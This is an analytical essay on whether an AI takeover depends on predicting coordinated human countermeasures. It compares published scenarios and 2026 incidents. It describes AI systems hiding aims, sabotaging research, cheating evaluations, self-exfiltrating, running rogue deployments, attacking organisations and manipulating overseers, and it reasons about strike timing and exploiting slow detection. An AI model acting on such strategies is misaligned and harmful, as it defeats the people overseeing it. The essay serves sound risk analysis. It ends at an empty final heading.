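# Does a decisive AI takeover require anticipating coordinated human countermeasures?

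## What would an AI takeover be, and who could stop it?

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future against human wishes, and people cannot reverse it. A program that disabled a country's payment system for a week would cause a disaster but not a takeover, because people would repair the system and stay in charge. The best-known version of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues that just as the fate of gorillas now depends more on people than on gorillas, the fate of people might come to depend more on machines far more intelligent than they are than on people themselves.

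For years, most people who worried about an AI takeover thought it was a decade or more away. Some now think it could happen soon. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, who sees a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or the government is overthrown. It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. She expects that after a period of rapid self-improvement, AI systems could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones adds that such early dates are unusual even among people who fear these risks, most of whom think in terms of a few years.

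The words "overthrow" and "conflict" both imply an opposing side. In an AI takeover, people would notice what was happening, talk to each other and act. How much would the AI's success depend on foreseeing that?

### Takeover and smaller losses of control

Bostrom calls the lead that would make a takeover possible a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning technological and other advantages large enough to achieve complete world domination. A common historical comparison is the American monopoly on atomic bombs just after 1945. It is doubtful that this monopoly was large enough, since the bombs were few and the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory and army. Whether an advantage is decisive depends on how much damage the other side can absorb and how it can respond. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that a technology that would have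 let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not do so today, and that domination may require safety against present and future attacks, which is harder to achieve than the power to destroy.

An AI could do terrible harm without meeting that standard. It might kill a large part of humanity and perish in the process, leaving no one dominant. The AI-risk researcher Kaj Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, therefore proposed a weaker notion, *major strategic advantage*, which is enough of a lead to pose a catastrophic risk to society. His example is an AI that launches its plan too early and kills hundreds of millions of people. He also notes that an AI that turns on its developers may want only more freedom to act, or protection against stronger AI systems, rather than control of the world, so how much power it needs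 before acting will depend on its goals.

Two further terms describe events that could happen long before a takeover. *Self-exfiltration* means that an AI system copies itself to computers that its developer does not control. For example, a model might arrange to transfer its weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, to a rented server abroad. A *rogue deployment*, in METR's usage, is a set of AI agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This can happen entirely on a company's own computers, as when agents assigned to fix software use spare machines for a project that nobody approved.

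Of these, rogue deployments are the closest to what is possible today. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR, which had access to the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents lacked the means to make those deployments highly robust, that is, able to withstand serious security and monitoring, but METR expected robustness to grow substantially within months. The companies could withdraw silently and redact material, and METR says it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend or thought beside the point. The lack of robustness might come from failing to anticipate what defenders would do, but it might equally come from clumsy execution or a lack of places to run.

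### The defenders

A *countermeasure* is anything people do to detect, contain, shut down or defeat an AI system acting against them. The table lists who could take one, from the smallest body to the largest. It describes their general powers and doesn't assess how well they would use them.

| Defender | What it can observe | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's security staff | The model's logs, often its written reasoning, and its use of company computers | The model itself, while it runs on machines the developer controls |
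| The attacked firm | Traces of the intrusion in its own systems | Its own servers, accounts and credentials |
| Cloud and network providers | Who rents machines, how heavily they use them, where traffic goes; usually not what a program is for | Rented machines, customer accounts, connections |
| Police and national governments | Victims' reports, and whatever courts and intelligence services can obtain | By legal order or force, companies, data centres and networks on their territory |
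| Groups of states | Whatever their members agree to share | Jointly, refuges that no member could reach alone, and supplies such as chips |

In principle, the developer is best placed to stop a takeover, because it can see the model's activity and shut the model down. In practice, detection has been slow. After a run of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which models under test attacked real organisations, Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* observed that people took at least several days to detect the behaviour in every case, and weeks or months in some. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports, citing two OpenAI researchers, that models had been misbehaving on the company's servers for two months before some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

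That attack also shows that the organisation that detects an attack can be unable to shut down the models behind it. Hugging Face could see that someone was inside its systems, and it later reconstructed about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, but it could not shut down the models responsible. OpenAI could, but according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, at least a week passed after the first problematic behaviour before OpenAI realised that its own models were the attackers. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

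Closing such a gap takes a *coordinated response*, in which several bodies take countermeasures jointly. Governments have also begun to treat this as their concern. On 30 September 2026, METR's president told a US Senate subcommittee about AI agent incidents at a hearing on "rogue AI" (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

Individuals can sometimes block an AI's harmful actions without an institution. In a separate incident during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted a malicious update to an open-source software project. Understanding AI reports that the project's human owner spotted the code and rejected it.

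The slow detections are evidence against the idea that an AI must be a brilliant judge of its opponents, because an attacker needs little foresight against a defender who takes a week to notice. But the Hugging Face agents were after the answers to a test, and people may react much faster to an open bid for power. The summer's incidents are therefore weak evidence of how states would respond to one.

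### Three skills and three claims

Suppose some agents try to keep an unapproved project running inside a company. Each stage of the project builds on the last, so they would need enough *planning depth*, which is the number of dependent steps a system can plan and carry out. They would also need *reliable execution*, the ability to get each step right or repair the ones that go wrong. Finally, they would need *adversary modeling*, the ability to predict what opponents know, want and will do, including how they will react to one's own moves. The agents would have to judge what the security staff look at, what would make them suspicious, and whom they would call.

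*Scheming AIs*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023), gives a good example of adversary modeling. A scheming AI, in his sense, performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. It has to watch for chances to escape or defect, and Carlsmith suggests that developers could make this more difficult by making real chances harder to distinguish from traps. An AI that finds an unlocked door could plan and execute a flawless route through it and still lose, because it also needed to know why someone had left the door unlocked.

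People who argue about takeover often run together three claims about this skill.

The *necessity claim* is that takeover is impossible without adversary modeling. One coherent route to takeover without such modeling, even an unlikely one, would refute the claim.

The *most-routes claim* is that most of the plausible routes need the skill. It follows from the necessity claim, but it could be true even if the necessity claim is false. Assessing it requires listing the routes and estimating how likely each is. Sotala (2016), in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios*, counts four ways in which AI systems could gain a decisive advantage. In one of them, people gradually hand over control because AI makes up a growing part of the economy and the incentive to rely on it increases. There may be few countermeasures to predict along that route. Sotala adds that the routes can combine, so an AI that people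 had gradually made powerful might later find a way to become far more powerful suddenly.

The *weakest-skill claim* is that adversary modeling is the skill current AI systems lack most. Only measurements of those systems can support it. The claim could be true or false regardless of whether takeover requires adversary modeling.

The *binding skill* is the one whose improvement would raise the chance of success most, given the level of the others. Whether the weakest skill is the binding one depends on how the skills combine. If an attempt succeeds only when planning, prediction and execution all succeed, with independent chances of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 (invented numbers), the overall chance is the product, about 0.22. Prediction, the weakest skill, is the binding one in this case, because raising it by 0.1 lifts the overall chance to about 0.29, while the same gain in planning or execution lifts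 it only to about 0.24.

If overwhelming force can instead substitute for prediction, the AI wins either by predicting well or by being too strong to stop. With a 0.95 chance of being too strong, the same improvement in prediction raises the overall chance of winning only from 0.965 to 0.97. Much of the disagreement about takeover is over which of these two cases is closer to the truth.

### What the time horizon measures

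Planning depth has a familiar stand-in, METR's *time horizon*. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given reliability. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and times them, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success. In its simplest form the curve is

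P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon: when t equals h, the chance is one half. The horizon is a measure of difficulty. It does not give the time for which an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Nor does every task near the horizon behave like a coin toss. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied on the rest.

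METR warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable on the task suite it was using in mid-2026. It added the warning in May, when it added results for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6, a recent frontier model, falls below that limit at about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a forecaster whose median guess for the end of 2026 had been 24 hours, gives this figure but does not take it literally.

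There are good reasons for that caution. When METR (2026) announced version 1.1 of the suite, it disclosed that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for an AI than 2-minute ones. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Ramez Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that horizons on real work are far shorter than the benchmark implies, and that the gap is widening.

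The number also mixes two of the three skills. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, and cannot repair its errors, completes a hundred steps in a row only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds about 90% of the time, even if its foresight is no better. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, attributes the growth in the horizon primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, combined with better reasoning and use of tools. A rising horizon is therefore stronger evidence that agents can carry out long plans than that they look further ahead.

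METR's time horizon measurements reveal very little about adversary modeling, because the tasks mostly have no opponent. METR does not say this directly, but its description of the tasks suggests it. They are mainly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity problems, designed to be self-contained and well-specified, with success that a computer can check. METR's example of a typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. Those problems can be very hard, but they existed before the debugging began. A security team that sees the first fix and changes its plans poses a different kind of difficulty. METR contrasts its tasks with most jobs, which tend to involve other people and results that no algorithm can score, and it has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) named the restriction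 to software and research as an important weakness of the original study. The follow-up found similar exponential trends in other fields, at different absolute levels, but the fields it added, such as self-driving and computer use, are not really contests with a determined opponent either.

METR's reviewers, who check the runs for cheating, may be the nearest thing to an opponent in these tests. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same standard set-up, and its time horizon estimate depended heavily on how it treated those runs. The model was good at finding weaknesses in the tests, but we cannot tell from a time horizon whether it had any idea what the reviewers would notice.

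METR widened the suite in November 2026 and published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update includes much longer tasks and some that call for judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgment than at coding. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This sort of judgment is closer than debugging to what an AI would need against human defenders, though nobody in either exercise was trying to outwit the model.

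## How much do published takeover scenarios depend on predicting the human response?

An AI that wanted to take over would have to deal with the people who could stop it. It could hide from them, overpower them, win them over, or wait until they had handed it what it needed. Published takeover scenarios combine these approaches differently, so some depend far more than others on the AI predicting what people will do. To compare the scenarios, it helps to ask when people first notice that something is wrong, what they do about it, why their response fails, and whether the AI foresees that response or the defenders fail on their own.

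The scenarios are useful as a record of which steps their authors thought they had to explain. They are not evidence that a takeover would happen in any particular way, because an author can give an imaginary AI as much foresight as the plot needs.

### Hiding until it is safe to strike

Bostrom divides a takeover into four phases. In the first, researchers build an AI that helps improve itself. In the second, the AI takes over most of that work and becomes far more intelligent than people. In the third, covert preparation, it develops a long-term plan and may hide its intentions so that its programmers do not shut it down. In the fourth, overt implementation, it is so capable that it no longer needs to hide.

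Bostrom calls an AI's change from cooperation to open hostility the *treacherous turn*. A weak AI with hostile aims has good reason to behave well, since people could still switch it off. Once it is strong enough, it stops pretending without warning. Developers therefore learn little from good behaviour in testing, because a friendly AI and a patient hostile one would both show it.

The AI in this story must at least predict that people would shut it down if they learned what it wanted. It does not need to know who would find out first or which governments would cooperate. Staying hidden is harder, because the AI has to know what its overseers can see. Choosing when to strike is harder still, because it must compare its own strength with everything people could do together once they found out. If it gets this comparison wrong, it may act too early, like the AI in Sotala's example that kills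 hundreds of millions of people.

An AI that is bad at predicting its opponents could compensate by waiting until it is far stronger than it needs to be, but in the meantime its developers might discover its aims or replace it with a newer model. Suppose the chance of this is 5% each month (an invented figure). An AI that knows it needs three months to become strong enough has about an 86% chance of getting there undisturbed. If it is so unsure of the human response that it waits another year, its chance falls to about 46%. Predicting the human response well therefore matters most for an AI that is likely to be discovered or replaced if it waits.

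Bostrom avoids much of this difficulty by assuming an extraordinarily capable AI. The reading guide *Superintelligence 8* explains that he gives it "superpowers" in areas such as strategy, and that a skill counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI with that much strategic skill would by definition predict people well, so the scenario isn't evidence about whether adversary modeling would be hard for an AI to acquire.

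Bostrom also limits his conclusion to a superintelligence that has no intellectual peers and acts "in the absence of effective safety measures arranged by humans in advance". In his account, the defenders' best chance comes before the AI is superintelligent. He leaves open how an AI would fare against people who had used that time well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a takeover whose overt phase is almost instantaneous. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like those of people, and especially AI much smarter than people. In his example, an AI invents a weapon far beyond human technology and kills everyone at the same moment. It would "strike before they know they're in a battle". The AI would not need to predict the human response because nobody would organise one.

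He offers this as a lower bound on what a very intelligent AI could do, not as a forecast. Proving that this particular weapon could not work would not refute him, because the AI might find another. But the example shows how much the argument depends on surprise. The AI still needs people before it attacks, including someone who helps it without knowing what it is. It has to understand that person well enough not to arouse suspicion, which is much easier than foreseeing how several governments would act once they knew of the threat.

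The AI also has to decide when it is ready. In MIRI's text, it seriously considers the option once it "fully expects it can defeat its creators" and sees little chance that another month of growth would change its plan. That expectation could be wrong. One of Yudkowsky's central points is that people must make a dangerous AI safe on the first critical try, because a failure kills them. A hostile AI has a similar problem, because it can rehearse parts of its plan in private but cannot hold a practice war against humanity, and a failed first attack would alert everyone.

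Yudkowsky could reply to this in two ways. He expects very intelligent systems to learn from much less evidence than people need, so they might not need the practice. He also argues that training on human ratings rewards an AI for learning raters' systematic mistakes. If so, developers are already teaching their models to predict people. That is a good reason to expect AI systems to become skilled at judging what a rater will approve of, but less reason to expect them to know how an army, a cloud provider and a foreign government would respond to an attack, because no rater gives them feedback on that.

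### Winning by numbers

A takeover might not require an AI that is smarter than people. If training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 computer operations, and running one copy takes 10^14 operations a second, the computing power that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year each. The copies could earn money, pay for more computers and research how to run more copies on the same machines. In time they might rival the human population in numbers and resources.

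These AI systems are much easier to stop than those in Bostrom's or Yudkowsky's scenarios. Most of them run in a limited number of data centres, which people could shut down or attack if they recognised the threat. The AI systems therefore need somewhere safe to operate before they fight. They might get human allies to acquire property for them, or use a company's computers while appearing to do the company's work. They mostly behave well until they have a large enough foothold, like a population before a revolution that avoids isolated, hopeless revolts and waits for a chance to rise together.

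In this scenario, people see warning signs. They catch some AI systems misbehaving, but the incidents are scattered and the world keeps using AI. Later, people may suspect that a group of AI systems is gathering resources and still hesitate to attack it, much as countries hesitate to attack a small state that could do them serious damage.

This scenario requires more adversary modeling than a sudden strike does. The AI systems have to judge which incidents people will tolerate, which allies will keep quiet, and how much they can build before a government decides to act. A mistake about any of these could expose them while people can still win. The comparison with revolutions also favours the defenders. If a population can go from peace to fighting very quickly, so can people who realise that their AI systems have turned on them, and almost everyone would have a reason to join in. People sometimes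 fail to act together against a common danger, but AI systems whose plan relies on that failure would need some reason to expect it.

### Surviving discovery

*AI 2027*, a month-by-month story by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), describes the human response in more detail than any other published scenario. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind. AI takes over in one of the story's two endings, called "race".

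By September 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any person. Agent-4 aims to keep doing research and gaining influence, regardless of what people want. It sees no reason to break out of its data centre, because the company will let it design its successor, Agent-5, as long as it seems loyal. It intends to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4. It understands its overseers well enough to recognise many of their tests, which are shorter and simpler than its everyday work.

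In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 is then caught. An older model, Agent-3, finds that Agent-4 does better at some safety research when researchers disrupt its internal workings with random noise, as if it had been using some of its ability to sabotage the work. Tools that read Agent-4's internal activity also suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover when it has no reason to. Agent-4 knows how to look good in tests of its behaviour, but it does not prevent people from finding other kinds of evidence.

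AI 2027 describes a large human response. OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4, and a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and the White House sets up a joint committee with the company to oversee the project. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4, a result that two members could have reversed by changing sides.

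Agent-4 does not arrange that vote. The evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is only two months behind, and OpenBrain's leaders are too easily convinced that quick fixes have dealt with the problem. At the most dangerous moment in the story, Agent-4 has already failed to stay hidden and survives because the defenders disagree. In the other ending, according to AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain learns that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with those its developers intended, and shuts it down. Whether Agent-4's failure to model its adversaries is fatal or harmless therefore depends on what a few people decide.

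Stronger competition might help such an AI further. In the 2026 scenario, two American rivals are only one month behind OpenBrain, so any pause would do the company more harm. But each rival would also gain from exposing a dangerous model at OpenBrain, and would have the expertise to do it.

After the vote, predicting the human response becomes central to *AI 2027*. Agent-4 becomes more cautious to avoid proving the worried researchers right. Agent-5, which has access to the company's messages and email, knows what evidence would make the committee "slam the brakes" and makes sure none appears. In December 2027 it could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds back because people could still "pull the plug".

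Agent-5 instead gets officials to depend on its advice. It persuades the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying weapons, while Chinese AI systems make the same argument in Beijing. The two countries' AI systems then negotiate a peace and design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the AI systems' goals. By the time Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030, it runs an enormous robot economy, and everyone knows that people would lose a war against it. The final attack needs little foresight about human resistance, but the AI needed that foresight earlier, when resistance could still have succeeded.

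Kokotajlo and colleagues think an AI would need only modest skill at judging people to take over. They say their scenario would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics and persuasion as a typical corporate lobbyist. If they are right, a takeover could require adversary modeling without that requirement holding an AI back for long, since many people already have that much skill.

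The comparison with a lobbyist probably makes the task sound too easy, because Agent-5 would have to predict people's reactions more reliably than a lobbyist does, even if no more brilliantly. A lobbyist who misjudges a committee loses a vote and tries again next year. Agent-5 has 400,000 copies at work, and for months it must avoid any mistake serious enough to revive the case against it. Even a small rate of misjudgment adds up over so many occasions.

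*AI 2027* also does not explain why at least one countermeasure goes unused. In August 2027, officials and the company agree to set up an emergency system for shutting down data centres where anyone detects something suspicious. In the race ending, nobody uses it, even after the discovery of Agent-4's sabotage. Growing dependence on Agent-5 might explain why people don't want to use it by 2028, but not why nobody uses it in the autumn of 2027, when half the world is demanding a pause.

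### Defenders who fail on their own

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) uses a scenario to look for gaps in the American government's ability to detect and respond to an AI emergency. In the scenario, a company's new AI makes the company's research about ten times faster. Tests show that the AI can tell when people are evaluating it, will soon be able to deceive the scientists who oversee it, and can find serious new weaknesses in the software that contains it.

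People therefore notice the danger before the AI makes any determined attempt to escape. The company carries on because it fears that a less careful competitor would build a similar system and overtake it. Some employees are worried about national security but "aren't aware of who they are supposed to contact". Officials know that AI progress could suddenly accelerate beyond human control, but they focus more on China and on people misusing AI.

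The AI does contribute to this failure as a "strong political operator" that helps its allies argue that they should have power and that advocates of stricter safety measures should not. But most of the failure would have happened even if the AI had not understood people at all. Wasil and colleagues propose remedies consistent with this, including a hotline with trained staff, inspectors inside AI companies, response plans written in advance, and regular drills.

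The scenario relies heavily on gaps in government because it was designed to reveal them. Its assumption that officials ignore rogue AI is also out of date, since a US Senate subcommittee has now held a hearing on the subject. But a hearing is not a tested plan, and the scenario shows how an AI could benefit from the lack of a plan without knowing about it.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025), goes further and describes a scenario with no hostile plot. It argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes, fight and take part. As AI systems take over those roles, institutions will depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. Each step could look sensible to the firm or government that takes it. No single moment calls for an emergency response, and there may be no particular AI to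 shut down.

People might well notice this happening and object, but a company or country that held back alone would fall behind the others. Competition makes a coordinated response hard to organise, so an AI takeover could happen without anyone having to foresee and defeat one. Sotala had already listed this gradual route among his four, but this account explains more fully why people might not turn back.

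### Would the defenders stand still?

An AI that outwits a committee might still meet stronger defences later. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the race ending ignores this. He points out that the leading AI in the story gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. Yet people in the same story cure most diseases by 2029, and he thinks a civilisation that could do that would also be much harder to kill with a disease.

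As an illustration, Buterin suggests that cleaner indoor air might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, tests that immediately tell people they are infected might cut it threefold, and a simple boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures would reduce spread by a factor of 4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18. A person with measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, infects roughly 12 to 18 others in a population with no immunity. An 18-fold reduction would bring that down to one new case at most, so an outbreak would not grow. The calculation assumes that the measures work independently and that almost everyone adopts them, and he concedes that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous.

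Buterin makes similar arguments about hacking and persuasion. An attacker with the only superhuman bug-finder would have a large advantage, but if software developers had such tools too, they could find the bugs before releasing their programs. People facing a superhuman persuader could have their own AI advisers that were almost as capable. He admits that his optimism about computer security is unusual among experts.

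His defences need not win outright. He argues that an already powerful AI might decide not to risk an attack that was likely to fail even partly. Deterrence therefore depends on the AI's adversary modeling, because it works only if the AI can foresee the damage it would suffer. An AI that misjudged the defences might attack anyway, and might kill a great many people even if it lost.

*AI 2027* partly answers Buterin's objection, although Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it before he raised it. Buterin suggests that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and air filters. In the story, the second-strongest AI, DeepCent's, has made a deal with the strongest, Agent-5, at humanity's expense. By 2030 their joint successor also dominates the governments, media and industry that would have to organise the defences. Yudkowsky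 likewise thinks rival superintelligences would cooperate with each other and leave people out.

Buterin says his defences work only if local authorities outside the AI's control handle physical security, the AI cannot disable everyone's systems at once, and it does not dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. The disagreement is therefore about who controls the other powerful AI systems before the attack. If several of them reliably work for different groups of people, the attacking AI faces many defenders who may each respond differently, so it needs to predict far more. If those systems side with the attacker, better technology gives people little protection.

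Buterin's objection is stronger against the final massacre than against the takeover. People in the race ending lose control years before the biological attack, through lobbying, dependence and the arms race. Defenses against that attack, such as air filters, would not have changed the committee's vote. But the story also assumes that the two AI systems can make a deal despite their different goals, and it gives them a way to trust each other that people lack.

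### How much foresight each story requires

The table gives *AI 2027* two rows, because the AI's ability to predict people matters much more after the committee's vote than before it.

| Scenario | When do people notice? | What do they do? | Why does it fail? | Does the AI foresee it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | When the AI stops hiding | Little, unless they arranged safety measures "in advance" | The AI is already far stronger | Yes, in outline: it hides to avoid shutdown |
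| MIRI | At the moment of attack, if at all | Nothing | They die "before they know they're in a battle" | It prevents a response and so need not predict one in detail |
| Human-level AI systems in vast numbers | They see scattered incidents early, the full threat late | They shut down some AI systems and hesitate over the rest | The others have safe places to operate | Implied: they wait for a good opportunity |
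| *AI 2027*, up to the vote | September 2027 | They investigate, protest and set up a committee | The committee fears losing to China | No: "It gets caught" |
| *AI 2027*, after the vote | A few people remain suspicious | They write warnings that others ignore | The AI controls the evidence, and later the economy and weapons | Yes: people could "pull the plug" |
| Wasil and colleagues | Before the AI tries in earnest to escape | They run tests and worry | Competition, and no plan or contact point | Partly: it is a "strong political operator" |
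| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradually, with no decisive moment | They may object, but separately | Holding back alone is too costly | It does not have to |

Only the later part of *AI 2027* shows an AI predicting a specific countermeasure and changing its plan in response. The story of many human-level AI systems depends on the same kind of foresight but assumes it without showing it. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's AI systems need secrecy at first, then an advantage so large that the human response hardly matters. Whether any AI could have such an advantage is a separate question.

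In Wasil and colleagues' scenario and in the committee's vote, the defenders fail because of rivalry and poor preparation, which would defeat them regardless of what the AI understood. The other accounts explain the failure less fully. *AI 2027* never explains why the shutdown system goes unused, and the revolution comparison assumes that people will unite more slowly than their opponents.

*Gradual Disempowerment* counts against the claim that a takeover must involve anticipating coordinated countermeasures, because it describes a coherent takeover with nobody to outwit. The published scenarios support only a weaker version of the claim that most routes involve it. In most of them, the AI has to realise that people would stop it if they knew what it wanted, but far fewer require it to predict how companies and governments would act together. Counting scenarios is also a poor guide to probabilities,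 because a small group of writers who know each other's work produced most of them.

How much foresight the AI needs depends heavily on how large a lead the author gives it and how divided the defenders are. An AI with a small lead would have to predict the human response very well if people had caught it early and agreed on what to do. None of these scenarios describes an AI winning under those conditions.

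## Could an AI win without predicting how people would respond?

An AI that was bad at predicting people might still beat them if it had some other advantage, such as being too fast, powerful or numerous to stop, or too useful to switch off. But it would also have to know whether it was fast or powerful enough, and that depends partly on the people it was up against.

### Speed

Suppose an AI has prepared in secret and then does something people can see. It can win by speed alone if

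T_win < T_detect + T_decide + T_act

T_win is the time from that first visible act until people can no longer reverse the takeover. The other three terms are the times people need to recognise the attack, agree on what to do, and do it. These times add up like this only if the steps happen one after another. For example, a technician who pulls out a cable without waiting for permission shortens the total.

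Detection can be slow even for well-funded defenders. In March 2020, hackers began slipping malicious code into updates for SolarWinds' network software, which many American government agencies used. The security firm FireEye found it about nine months later. Defenders also have to work out who is attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which a simulated US National Security Council responded to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. According to RAND, the players badly needed to know who was responsible, but they did not learn that it was AI agents until about a week into the game. The designers chose that delay, so it doesn't show how long a real investigation would take. But an AI could gain time if governments first blamed each other.

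Decisions can take longer still. Other governments knew within days that Japanese troops had seized the Manchurian city of Mukden in September 1931. The League of Nations sent a commission, waited until October 1932 for its report, and adopted it in February 1933. By then Japan had been running Manchuria through a puppet state for almost a year.

People can also act very quickly. On 11 September 2001, about an hour after the first hijacked plane hit the World Trade Center, American air traffic managers ordered every civilian aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport, an order nobody had given before. About 4,500 aircraft landed, and the skies were almost empty by shortly after noon. An AI that had learned about collective action from the League of Nations would have badly misjudged how the air traffic managers would respond.

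Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that some AI incidents could move faster than any human decision. One remedy he suggests is a "circuit breaker", an automatic shut-off that people install beforehand, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market crashes. This would cut decision time to almost nothing, but he recommends it mainly for accidents. Against a hostile AI, which would adapt to whatever people did, he prefers a planned series of increasingly severe measures that people authorise as they go. He also points out that people would have to do more than switch the AI off, because if dormant copies survived, the problem would return as soon as people turned their systems back on.

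An AI that could finish a takeover within an hour would have little need to predict the human response. If it needed a month, it would have to know whether it faced something like the League or something like the air traffic managers. Most published scenarios involve robots, factories or weapons that take much longer than an hour to build, so an AI could rely on speed instead of prediction only if it hid those preparations or people didn't object to them.

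### Power, numbers and dependence

The simplest way an AI could win without predicting people's responses is to be powerful enough to win even if they responded as quickly and sensibly as they could. It is hard to show that an AI would be that powerful. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, adapt and survive would fail, across the many places and circumstances in which people live. Evidence that an AI could carry out one step of a takeover does not show that it could carry out the others. For example, an AI that no one could keep out of their computers might still be unable to overcome a power cut.

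History's most lopsided victories also involved more understanding of people than the legends suggest. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with about a thousand Spaniards, who had much better weapons and the accidental help of a smallpox epidemic. But he also had tens of thousands of local allies, whom he recruited by finding out who hated the Aztecs.

Large numbers could also help an AI by letting many copies each try a different plan. Only one would have to succeed, and none would need to know where people were least prepared. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success (an invented figure), the chance that at least one of 300 independent attempts worked would be 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

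The attempts would not be independent, though, because people learn from the early ones. On 11 September, hijackers took four planes and hit their targets with three. Until that morning, passengers had good reason to stay in their seats, since most hijackers wanted to negotiate. But a little over an hour after the first crash, passengers on the fourth plane, who had heard by phone what had happened to the others, fought back and stopped it from reaching its target.

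Having many copies may therefore help an AI survive more than it helps it win, since a copy that nobody can find does not yet control anything. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) warns that finding rogue AI systems could be very difficult or effectively impossible, and that shutting one down would be much harder once it had spread widely across personal computers.

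Finally, people might depend on an AI too much to switch it off. Gruetzemacher lists this among the ways of losing control by accident, either because people rely on AI systems for so long that they lose the skills to manage without them, or because they can't collectively agree to shut them down. The AI would not have to predict a shutdown, because people would already have ruled it out.

However, anyone who relies on others' dependence may overestimate it. In 2021 Germany bought more than half of its imported gas from Russia. It kept buying after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, which shows that dependence can hold people back. But when Russia cut off its main pipeline to Germany that summer, Germany coped by finding other suppliers, using less gas, and opening its first terminal for liquefied gas in December.

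An AI might also depend on people. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) describes the view that people will keep their bargaining power for as long as AI needs what they supply. As its title suggests, the paper casts doubt on whether such a relationship would last once one side became much more capable. Even so, an AI that relied on people to run power stations and make chips could destroy its own supplies by turning on them too early, so it would need to know how much of its support depended on their cooperation.

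### What an AI could not know in advance

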